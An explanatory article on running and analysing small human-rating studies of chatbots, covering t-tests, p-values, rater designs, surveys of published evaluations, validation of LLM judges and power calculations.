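# Human evaluation of chatbots with few raters: survey ratings, significance tests and reward models

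## How a chatbot rating study works

In a human evaluation of a chatbot, people judge its conversations or answers, usually by giving them a score. Researchers use this method when there is no answer key. A program can check whether a chatbot solved an equation, but whether a conversation was engaging depends on how the person who had it experienced it. Older automatic scores count the words a reply shares with a reference reply, and Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) report in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that these scores correlate only weakly with human judgement.

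In a typical small study, each rater talks to a chatbot or reads its output, then answers a question such as "How engaging was the chatbot?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Such answers are called Likert ratings, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced ordered scales of this kind in 1932. Often the rater is instead asked to agree or disagree with a statement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people who had talked to a chatbot responded to eight such statements, including "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot." Researchers then average the ratings for each chatbot or version being compared, and often run a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance variation would produce.

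### Twenty raters and two chatbots

In a hypothetical study, a team recruits twenty people and randomly assigns ten to chatbot A and ten to chatbot B. Each person has one conversation and gives one rating from 1 to 5. A averages 4.0 and B averages 3.5. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their group's average, is 1.0 in both groups.

These numbers are round but typical. When Smith and colleagues had people rate four chatbots at the end of a conversation, the average ratings ranged from 3.30 to 4.49 and the standard deviations from 0.8 to 1.3. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the standard deviations were between 0.85 and 1.46 on three of the statements, which covered how engaging and helpful the chatbot was and whether it put the user first.

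So A leads by half a point. With ten people in a group, though, averages move easily: if one of A's raters had given a 2 instead of a 5, A's average would have dropped by 0.3 and taken more than half of the lead with it. The t-test puts a figure on this instability. It starts with the standard error, the amount by which the gap would typically vary from one such study to the next:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{10} + \frac{1.0^2}{10}} = 0.447$$

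Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the t-statistic, 0.5 / 0.447 = 1.12. How unusual that value is depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of ratings minus the two averages the team estimated from them, or 18 here. If the chatbots did not truly differ, chance alone would produce a t at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 28% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.28. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which in this study would have required a t of 2.10, or a gap of 0.94 points.

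The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval for the true gap. It runs from −0.44 to 1.44, which is 2.10 standard errors on either side of the observed gap.

### What a p-value of 0.28 means

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published by the American Statistical Association, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Under the model for the invented study, the people who might have rated A and B find them equally good. If that and the test's other assumptions were true, about 28 in 100 such studies would show a gap of half a point or more.

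The calculation behind the 0.28 assumes that the chatbots are equal, so 0.28 cannot be the probability that they are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misinterpretation first among 25 common errors.

The study has not shown that A is better or that the two are equal. A second t-test on the same data can check a true gap of one point in A's favour. The observed gap of half a point is 0.5 below that, so t is −1.12 and p is again 0.28. The ratings therefore fit a one-point advantage for A exactly as well as they fit no advantage, and they fit a half-point advantage better than either. The 95% confidence interval contains every true gap for which such a test gives p above 0.05. Here it runs from almost half a point in B's favour to almost a point and a half in A's, on a scale that spans only four points. Over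 many studies in which the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true gap, though any single interval either contains it or does not.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers mistakenly report a non-significant result as "no effect". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, compare heart rates in two small groups, get the same p-value as the A/B study, 0.28, and class the result as inconclusive. They explain that to show two things are practically equal, a researcher must first fix the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the data rule out a larger one in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to lie wholly inside those bounds. Suppose a developer decides that any gap below half a point is too small to matter. The 90% interval in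 the A/B study runs from −0.28 to 1.28, so half of it lies above the upper bound. To report that A and B performed equally well, the team would need a much narrower interval than its twenty raters have provided.

Researchers measure how large the difference is with an effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, here 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. Neither the t-statistic nor the p-value measures this. A common convention treats an effect size of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect size does not grow with the number of raters, but the p-value generally shrinks as raters are added if there is a true difference. With 40 raters for each chatbot and the same averages and spread, p would have been about 0.03 and the effect size still 0.5. A study's statistical power is how likely it is to detect an effect of a given size, and a team can calculate it before recruiting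 anyone.

### What the rater sees

In the A/B study, each rater gives one chatbot a single score, without seeing another chatbot for comparison. The rater supplies the standard, which might be an earlier chatbot, a friend or a vague idea of what deserves a 4. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater instead sees the output of two systems and chooses the better one. Smith and colleagues ran this in two forms. In one, the rater chatted with what looked like a single partner and at every turn picked one of two candidate replies, each from a different model, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In the other, the rater read two finished conversations and said which speaker they would prefer to talk to. Raters don't have to agree on what a 4 is to make these choices, but the result is a preference between two systems, so a team that adds a third has to collect new comparisons.

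A rater may score a conversation they had themselves or the transcript of somebody else's. Transcripts are convenient because several people can score the same one, and a team can reuse old conversations when comparing them with a new system's. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared the two kinds of rating using 1,920 dialogues between people and four chatbots. The people rated their dialogues straight afterwards, and three transcript readers later provided ratings for each rating task. The correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none, was 0.32 for individual dialogues. For whole chatbots it was 0.97, although a correlation based only on rank order was 0.61. The readers could therefore detect broad differences between chatbots, but they often disagreed with the participants about a particular chat.

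A drawback of live conversations is that only the person who had the conversation can rate it at first hand. If someone in the A/B study gives a 2, the rating alone can't distinguish between a poor chatbot, a harsh rater and a conversation that happened to go badly.

### Who rates which system

The A/B study has a nested design, meaning that each rater scores only one chatbot. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) uses the same design on a larger scale. Of its 90 young caregivers, 45 talked to a general-purpose language model and 45 to a version fine-tuned for caregivers. Each participant rated their chatbot overall from 1 to 10 and its tone from 1 to 5.

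In a crossed design, every rater scores every system. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a paper on customer-service chatbots, reports a user study in which six participants each held five conversations with every system. The order was random for each participant, because someone who is tired or has just used a very good chatbot may judge the next one differently.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) sets out the different t-tests for the two designs. A nested design uses the independent-samples test worked through above, while a crossed design uses a paired test on the difference between each rater's two scores. The paired test removes the effect of a rater's general generosity, because scoring both chatbots a point too high leaves the difference unchanged.

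Suppose instead that ten people had rated both A and B, with the same averages and standard deviations, and with a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores. The standard error falls from 0.447 to 0.316 and t rises to 1.58. With 9 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.15, which is still not significant, but the study needs only half as many people for the same twenty conversations. Personal taste still affects the results, because some raters like A's manner more than B's. If each rater has only one conversation with each chatbot, nobody can distinguish that preference from chance variation between conversations. Repeated conversations, like the five in the customer-service study, make it possible to separate the two.

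Crossing can extend to the items, the things people rate. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), every rater scored every model's answer to every question. This design lets researchers estimate how much the scores vary by model, question and rater.

Three designs are easy to confuse, because a paper might describe any of them as having "one rater":

| Design | Ratings of chatbot A | Ratings of chatbot B |
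|---|---|---|
| One rater for each system | Ann scores all of A's answers | Ben scores all of B's answers |
| Many raters who each see one system | Ten people score one conversation each | Ten other people score one conversation each |
| One rater for each item, who scores all systems on it | Ann scores A's answer to question 1, Ben scores A's answer to question 2 | Ann scores B's answer to question 1, Ben scores B's answer to question 2 |

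Ways of assigning raters differ in which effects they can separate. If Ann is the only rater for system A, her leniency can't be separated from the system's quality, however many answers she scores. With ten raters for each system, differences in leniency partly average out and show up in the standard deviation. If Ann scores both systems on question 1, her leniency raises both scores and largely cancels in the comparison, though it still can't be separated from the question's difficulty. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) notes that without a rule for assigning raters, most of one system's outputs may go to a particularly lenient rater, which raises that system's score.

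### Four inferences

Suppose the A/B study had produced a significant result, reported as "A is better than B". A reader who accepts that claim accepts four inferences.

A rating study generalizes from its raters to other people. Statisticians call raters a random factor when they treat them as a sample from a larger population that the conclusion should cover. How much this matters depends on how much raters differ. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found large differences in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, in which 124 crowd workers used 1-to-5 scales to rate 200 transcripts of one person recommending films to another. Differences in the raters' strictness outweighed differences between the dialogues. Even for satisfaction, one of the two most reliable qualities, the dialogue accounted for only about 30% of the variation in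 single ratings; for humanness it was 12%. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on one rater's score. The pool of raters can also change over time. Smith and colleagues found that single-chatbot scores depended strongly on the day of collection, so they ran all four of their chatbots at the same time.

Researchers also generalize from the conversations in a study to other conversations. Smith and colleagues had every conversation open with "Hi!" and end after six turns on each side, with the rater playing a given character. Results from such chats are only indirect evidence about an hour of tutoring. In the A/B study, each rater had a different conversation, so the standard deviation already includes some of the variation between conversations, but only conversations of the kind the team asked for. If all twenty people had planned a holiday, the result would be about planning holidays.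 Judd and colleagues warn that when several raters score the same few items, averaging over the items and then ignoring them can produce far too many false positives if the conclusion is meant to cover new items.

Inferring a chatbot's quality from its average rating is also uncertain. Averaging treats the distance from 3 to 4 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5, which statisticians dispute. Raters may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In the film transcripts, ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system were so closely correlated that Müller and colleagues attribute them to one overall impression, a halo effect. Ratings are also self-reports, so someone can rate a chatbot as helpful even though it left them with a wrong answer. Developers make the same inference from ratings to quality when they train a reward model, a program that predicts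 which responses people prefer, and use its predictions to train a chatbot.

The last step is to infer a real difference from the test result. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind it, and "A and B are equal" is only one of them. The p-value may be small because people were not assigned to chatbots at random, or because the team chose which result to present after seeing them all. A questionnaire with eight statements gives eight comparisons. If the chatbots did not differ and the eight answers were independent of one another, at least one comparison would fall below 0.05 in about a third of studies. Answers from the same person are rarely independent, so the true figure would differ, but a reader who sees only the one significant comparison cannot correct for the other seven. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers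 to disclose every hypothesis they explored and every p-value they computed.

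## Surveys of published studies: raters, scales and tests in use

The A/B study had twenty raters, who gave one rating each. A typical published evaluation has fewer raters, each scoring many more items. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how researchers run these evaluations and what they disclose about them.

The researchers started with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and its regional chapters, where much of the research on language models appears. A keyword search for terms such as "dialogue" and "summarization" narrowed these to 8,408. Three language models then classified each paper by majority vote on two criteria: whether it dealt with long free-form text, which excluded translation and code, and whether people had judged the output. The first criterion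 was met by 3,620 papers, and both were met by 1,891. To estimate how many papers this step had wrongly rejected, the researchers read 50 of the long-form papers classified as having no human evaluation and found that 3 of the 50 did have one.

Five people hand-coded a sample of 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, drawn from the 1,891. They found that 72 didn't belong in the sample, which left 284. For each of these, they answered up to 37 questions about the paper's first human evaluation. They coded leniently, giving credit for any information on a point, even if it was inadequate.

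### Three raters and 170 items

Among the papers that gave the figures, the median number of raters was 3 and the median number of items was 170. Three raters was the most common number (32%), followed by two (20%). The number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. The number of raters was missing from 23% of papers, and the number of items from 15%. Dialogue was the most common task, with 40 papers, ahead of summarization and safety testing with 26 each.

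A study of this size covers many outputs but very few people. Suppose three raters each score both systems on all 170 items, and the team wants its conclusion to hold for other raters. A paired t-test on the three raters' average differences between the systems has 2 degrees of freedom, so t must reach 4.30 for significance, compared with 2.10 in the A/B study. A test that treats the 170 items as the sample has a much lower threshold, but its conclusion applies only to how these three people would score other outputs.

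Of the papers that described their raters, half used people they called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. An author who knows which system is new has a stake in the scores.

The 1-to-5 scale is one of several common formats. Mei and colleagues found yes/no judgements in 26% of papers, side-by-side comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22%, numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and rankings in 3%. Some papers used more than one format. The coders counted Likert scales, whose points have labels such as "agree", separately from scales that use numbers without labels, so a 1-to-5 rating could fall under either heading.

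Only 9% of papers gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for their human ratings. The coders did not count significance tests in this figure, so some of the other 91% may well have reported t-tests. But a reader who knew only that A averaged 4.0 and B averaged 3.5 could not calculate the p-value of 0.28 or judge how much the lead might change with other raters. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to decide how many items to rate.

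Forty-six percent of the papers reported inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same item the same score. Researchers usually express it as a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Mei and colleagues don't always treat a missing coefficient as a fault. A coefficient may add little if, for instance, raters settle each disagreement by discussion. Agreement may be low because the instructions were unclear or because the quality being judged is a matter of taste.

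Like the studies it covers, the survey has the weakness of relying on a few people's judgements. The researchers measured their coders' agreement on only five papers, comparing three of the coders with a consensus of the two lead authors. On yes/no questions, the coders matched the consensus 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Kappa is lower because it corrects for matches expected by chance. These two figures imply that coders answering at random, with the same proportions of yes and no, would have matched about 61% of the time. A later passage in the paper instead gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for yes/no questions. It also gives a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions, where the earlier figure was 0.52.

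Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had similar trouble when they coded 72 rating and labelling tasks by hand, with an alpha of 0.585 between coders. Agreement was high on clear-cut facts, such as raters' pay and which agreement coefficient a paper used, and lower on details that papers often describe vaguely, such as raters' expertise and quality control. This suggests that Mei and colleagues' figures for agreement coefficients and power analyses are more reliable than their finding that about half of papers included guidelines for raters.

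Both surveys record what researchers reported. A team may have trained its raters carefully without mentioning it, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly do not treat missing information as evidence that a step was skipped. A small panel also does not make a paper's conclusion wrong, since three raters can be enough to detect a large difference. Attempts to rerun published evaluations test the conclusions more directly.

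### What has changed since 2018

Small panels were already normal before ChatGPT. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences and found a median of 4 raters and 100 items. Panel size differed by type of rater, with one to four experts in 14 papers and 10 to 60 ordinary readers in 13 others. In 83% of the papers that gave the figures, all raters saw all items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed papers from a 2019 conference and found that three ratings per item was the most common number.

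The five-point Likert scale was the most popular format in 2018, with preference judgements second. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, looked at how researchers analysed such scales. Of 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences, 85 used a rating or Likert scale. Amidei and colleagues inferred from the statistics in each paper whether the researchers had treated the answers as ordinal data, which only have an order, or as interval data, which have the equal steps that averaging assumes. They classed 68 of the 85 papers as interval, 14 as ordinal and 3 as unclear. Only 3 of the 68 justified the choice. The preferred significance tests for interval data were the t-test and analysis of variance, which extends the t-test's comparison of averages to three or more groups.

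Part of the problem is that papers use "Likert scale" differently from Likert, who combined a person's responses to several related statements into one score. Amidei and colleagues found just one paper that did this. The others analysed each statement separately, which makes the assumption of equal steps harder to defend, because one rater may see a wide gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" where another sees hardly any. Amidei and colleagues don't call all these t-tests invalid, but they ask authors to justify their choice. They cite research in which such tests held up well on ordinal data, and examples where the tests produced false positives or missed real differences.

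Since then the median number of items has risen from 100 to 170, while the median number of raters has fallen from 4 to 3. Disclosure has improved more clearly. The share of papers stating how many raters they had rose from 55% in 2018 to 77% in the survey by Mei and colleagues, and the share reporting agreement rose from 12.5% to 46%. Some of the change could come from the choice of papers, since the older sample includes machine translation and the newer one covers only long-form text.

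Kunilovskaya and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying one coding scheme to the whole period. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, after checking the model against their hand-coded set. Disclosure improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a reporting checklist. Throughout the period, researchers documented their raters less fully when evaluating a model than when building a dataset.

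Significance testing shows no such trend. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) covers recent papers on summarization, and *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviews a broader set of 173 papers:

| Survey | Papers covered | Reported a significance test | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues | Text generation, 2018 | 33% | 12.5% |
| *Revisiting the Gold Standard* | 39 summarization papers with human evaluation | 27 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
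| *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* | 173 papers | 16% | 34% |
| Mei and colleagues | 284 papers on long-form text, 2024–2025 | Not counted | 46% |

The share of papers with a significance test varies fourfold across surveys, in no consistent direction, so it seems to depend heavily on which papers a survey includes. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* found no power analysis in its 39 papers and notes that an earlier survey, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), also found none. Mei and colleagues found none in the 284 papers they coded.

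### Health studies and user studies

Doctors and health researchers also test chatbots, often by asking a few clinicians to rate answers to medical questions. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 such studies, all but one of which tested ChatGPT. Of these, 22 had one or two raters, 25 had three to five and 21 had six or more, while the other three didn't describe their panels clearly enough to classify. The raters were usually clinicians from a single specialty. The most common scale was the five-point Likert, used in 24 studies. Many of the papers listed limitations of their ratings, most often subjectivity, followed in clinical studies by having too few raters.

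*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review of 142 studies, also reports how many outputs were rated. Most of the studies had no more than 20 raters and 100 outputs. Studies of patient education had a median of 4 raters and 48 outputs. For systems that help clinicians make decisions, the medians were 2 and 22, even though mistakes there can be especially dangerous. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters are harder and more expensive to recruit for this work. With only 22 outputs, a team also can't be very confident about how the system would handle other cases.

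The t-test was the most common statistical test in the 142 studies, but only 17 used it. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, appeared in 11. Tam and colleagues also checked whether raters knew where an answer came from, since someone who distrusts chatbots may mark down anything they know a chatbot wrote. Of the studies, 41 reported that the raters didn't know, and 80 gave no information.

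In human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, the rater is more often the person who used the chatbot. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies of chatbots that help people complete a task, such as solving a customer's problem. They searched computing databases in December 2021, so nearly all of this work predates the current generation of chatbots. The most common measures included user satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency. However, different teams defined and measured the same quality in different ways, so two satisfaction scores may not be comparable even if both use a 1-to-5 scale.

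The number of participants in user studies varies widely. The customer-service study described earlier had six, and the study of young caregivers had 90. Larger panels are easier to recruit when participants need no special expertise, and each member usually gives only a few ratings. Similarly, Tam and colleagues found that health care studies with more raters tended to have fewer outputs.

Few studies of generated text measure whether a system helps people do something. Van der Lee and colleagues found 3 among the 89 papers they reviewed, whereas a review of work from 2005 to 2014 put the share at nearly 25%. They suggest that researchers had moved towards narrower tasks, for which judging the text itself may be enough.

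### Ratings as a yardstick for automated judges

Many researchers now have a language model, often called an LLM judge, score outputs or pick the better of two. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Among papers on long-form text, Mei and colleagues found that the share with human evaluation fell from about 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

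After allowing for year, task and conference, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 28% more likely than others to include human evaluation, so judges have not simply replaced raters. Some of these papers use human ratings for a new purpose, to show that the judge can be trusted. Mei and colleagues say this use is rising, but their figures are uneven. At one annual conference, the share of papers in which people and a judge rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. A language model classified the papers, and it matched human coders on this question only 76% of the time.

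Many papers that use an LLM judge don't compare its scores with people's. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that 254 of 679 did. Another 179 had both kinds of score but didn't compare them. In about three-quarters of those, the judge and the raters had assessed at least one quality in common, so a comparison was probably possible. In the 70 papers the researchers examined closely, the judges' scores correlated moderately with people's ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

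Healthcare studies that use LLMs as judges often involve few human experts or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Some panels are larger, such as the 262 physicians used for the benchmark HealthBench.

A weak panel does more damage when it is used to check an LLM judge than in a single comparison of two chatbots. If the only rater is lenient, an equally lenient judge will pass the check, and the team may then use it to score thousands of outputs that nobody reads. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three LLM judges to decide whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. The judges agreed with one human rater on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. Each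 person had labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims, so the gap could come from the raters or from the claims, as in the design where Ann scores one system and Ben scores the other. Samples of this size also give imprecise estimates. With 90% agreement on 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

Researchers often argue that an automated judge is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. That comparison is fair only if both sides use the same kind of score. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), five people, four of whom wrote the paper, rated 198 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with three ratings per answer. The judge agreed with the average of the three ratings better than individual raters agreed with each other. The paper attributes this to averaging, which smooths out each person's quirks.

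A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that any two raters' scores correlate at *r*, that their errors are independent and equally large, and that the judge is no better than one more rater. Its correlation with the average of *k* raters is then

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

With three raters and *r* = 0.4, this comes to 0.52. The judge appears to beat the human figure of 0.40, although it is exactly as noisy as a person. A judge can also look worse than it is. Under the same assumptions, a judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate at only 0.63 with a single rater, because of the rater's own errors. Someone who saw 0.63 could not tell whether the errors came from the judge or the rater.

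A judge may agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does without drawing the same fine distinctions as the experts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge classified what chatbots did when users disagreed with them. To check it, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of those. One question, with four possible answers, was whether the chatbot kept or gave up its claim. Kappa on this question was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper concludes that the categories were hard for everyone to apply. But where the two experts agreed, the judge gave the same answer only 45% of the time, and 85% of the time once the four categories were merged into two.

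Li and colleagues also warn that a judge from the same family of models as the chatbot it scores may share the chatbot's gaps in knowledge, so it can approve an error that it would make itself. A small panel may also miss the error, particularly if no member specializes in the relevant area, and the agreement figure will then be misleadingly high.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of reporting how well a judge agrees with human raters and then dropping the raters. It proposes that the judge score every item while people score a random subset. In the simplest version, the judge's average over all items is corrected by the average gap between human and judge scores on the subset. If people score those items 0.3 points lower than the judge does, the overall average drops by 0.3. The team can choose the number of human ratings to reach a target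 statistical power, and collect more of them for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. With this method, a poor judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. Lenient raters still bias it, because the correction moves the judge's average towards their standard.

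## Power calculations: what a small study can detect

A power analysis calculates how likely a planned study is to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues found no paper that had used one to choose its number of items, although the calculation for comparing two averages takes one line.

Suppose that A is half a point better than B, and that ratings of each have a standard deviation of 1.0. With ten raters per system, the observed gap must reach 0.94 points to be significant. Observed gaps would scatter around 0.5, so most would fall short. The study's power, or its chance of detecting the difference, is about 18%.

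The half point is an assumption here, and the half-point difference observed in the A/B study doesn't support it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* advises against computing power from a study's own result, because the answer only restates the p-value. A team needs a figure from outside the study, such as the smallest improvement that would matter to users. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, generally prefers that minimum to a guess at the true difference, which nobody knows in advance.

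### The sample-size formula

In a large study, the observed gap must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Observed gaps vary around the true one, and 80% of them exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With *n* raters per system and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives

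$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true gap. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* works through the same formula. An effect of half a standard deviation requires 63 raters per system, or 64 by an exact calculation based on the t-distribution. An effect of a fifth of a standard deviation requires about 390. Halving the effect quadruples the number of raters.

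The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a study with a fixed number of raters would detect with 80% power. For ten raters per system, this is about 1.3 standard deviations. In the A/B study, that is 1.3 points, or about a third of the scale's range.

The table assumes a standard deviation of one point. Its last column shows the average gap among significant results if the true gap is half a point.

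| Raters per system | Power to detect a true gap of 0.5 | Minimum detectable effect | Smallest observed gap with p below 0.05 | Average significant gap when the true gap is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 394 | over 99% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The third and fourth columns are easy to mix up. With ten raters per system, an observed gap of 0.94 is just significant. But a true gap of 0.94 would produce a significant result only about half the time, because the observed gap falls below the true one as often as above it.

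Some common goals need more raters than the table shows. If a team tests eight questionnaire statements and divides the 0.05 threshold by eight to limit false positives, it needs a little over 100 raters per system to detect a difference of half a standard deviation on any one statement. To show that two equally good chatbots differ by less than half a standard deviation, it needs about 70 per system. Even a study that meets the 80% target misses one real difference in five, and the target is only a convention, for which Lakens finds no solid justification.

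Side-by-side choices also need a fair number of raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* gives the example of a population in which 65% prefer system B. If each rater makes one choice, a study with 25 raters has about 30% power, and one with 100 has over 80%.

### Why significant results from small studies overstate

Low power also inflates the gaps that do reach significance. When the true gap is half a point and each system has ten raters, the observed gap must be nearly double the true one to be significant, though the exact threshold varies a little with the spread of the ratings. The average gap among significant results is about 1.1 points, more than twice the true gap. This happens even without mistakes or misreporting, because the significance threshold selects the studies in which chance widened the gap.

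Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%. They also define a sign error, a significant result in the wrong direction, which is rare unless power is below about 10%. In the A/B study, if A were truly better by half a point, roughly one significant result in a hundred would favour B. If A were better by only a tenth of a point, more than a quarter of significant results would favour B, and the average significant gap would be about ten times the true one.

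A large sample doesn't prevent this if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin re-examine a study of 2,972 people whose attractiveness had been rated from 1 to 5. It reported that 56% of the most attractive group's first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of about one percentage point or less. If the true difference was one point, a significant result from this study had a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

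Selective publication makes the published estimates too large on average. If a hundred teams ran the A/B study with a true gap of half a point and all of them published, their estimates would average close to 0.5. If only the teams with significant results published, about 18 papers would appear, with an average estimate of about 1.1. Another team that planned its study around a gap of 1.1 would calculate that it needed about 14 raters per system, which would give it only a 25% chance of detecting the true gap.

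It isn't clear how strongly this kind of selection operates in chatbot research. If journals and conferences favoured significant results, small studies would tend to report larger differences than big ones. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* found only a faint tendency, well within what chance could produce. Only 24% of the rating and comparison experiments it examined included significance tests, so p-values can't have been the main basis for selection. But 63% of the experiments had the best result marked in bold or with a star, and a team that presents its new system only when it comes out ahead will also overstate the gap, though less severely.

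*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts the warning but argues that these two error measures are of limited use for planning a study or interpreting its results. It recommends either reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could be significant, or correcting the estimate for bias. It also suggests testing whether a difference exceeds the smallest difference that matters, instead of zero. A team can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true difference. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends checking at the design stage whether an effect that large is plausible. In the A/B study the critical effect size is 0.94 standard deviations, so only a very large observed difference could be significant.

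### Three raters and 100 items

The simple formula does not apply when a few raters score many items, as in most published evaluations, because 300 ratings from three people are not 300 independent opinions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) estimates the power of such designs.

From the papers at a large 2019 conference on language processing, they took every Likert comparison between a new system and its best-performing competitor. This gave 117 comparisons from 41 papers. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so half a point on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.125. The differences between systems varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Sample sizes were more uniform, with 69% of the experiments using 100 items or fewer and 57% collecting three ratings per item.

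Papers rarely report how much their raters differ, so Card and colleagues estimated this from six larger sets of ratings, covering tasks such as summarization and translation, with between 15 and 176 raters each. They fitted a mixed-effects model, which splits the rating that rater *w* gives to item *i* into several parts:

$$\text{rating} = m + g_w + q_i + X\,(\delta + f_w + h_i) + \varepsilon$$

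Here *m* is a baseline average, *X* indicates which system produced the output, and δ is the true difference between the systems. The term *g* is a rater's general generosity, and *q* is how well an item turns out regardless of the system. The term *f* accounts for a rater favouring one system more than other raters do, and *h* accounts for a system doing especially well on some items. The last term, ε, is leftover noise.

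They used this model to simulate studies. They chose a true difference, a number of raters and a number of items, generated 200 sets of ratings in which every rater scored every item, and analysed each set with a mixed-effects regression. The estimated power was the share of sets that showed a significant difference in the right direction. They ran the simulations with a high-variance setting, which was typical of most of their datasets, and with a low-variance one.

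In the high-variance setting, a study with three raters and 100 items had too little power to detect true differences below about 0.2 (0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale). In the low-variance setting, the same design could detect moderate differences, but detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points) took ten or more raters per item.

A hand calculation shows where the high-variance figure comes from. The standard deviations in that setting were 0.11 for raters' leanings towards a system, 0.14 for the corresponding variation between items, and 0.26 for the leftover noise. With three raters and 100 items, the variance of the observed gap is

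$$\frac{0.11^2}{3} + \frac{0.14^2}{100} + \frac{2 \times 0.26^2}{300} = 0.0047$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.068, and 2.80 times that is 0.19. The first term makes up 86% of the variance, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only three people's preferences. For a gap of 0.125, the half point of the A/B study, power is about 45%.

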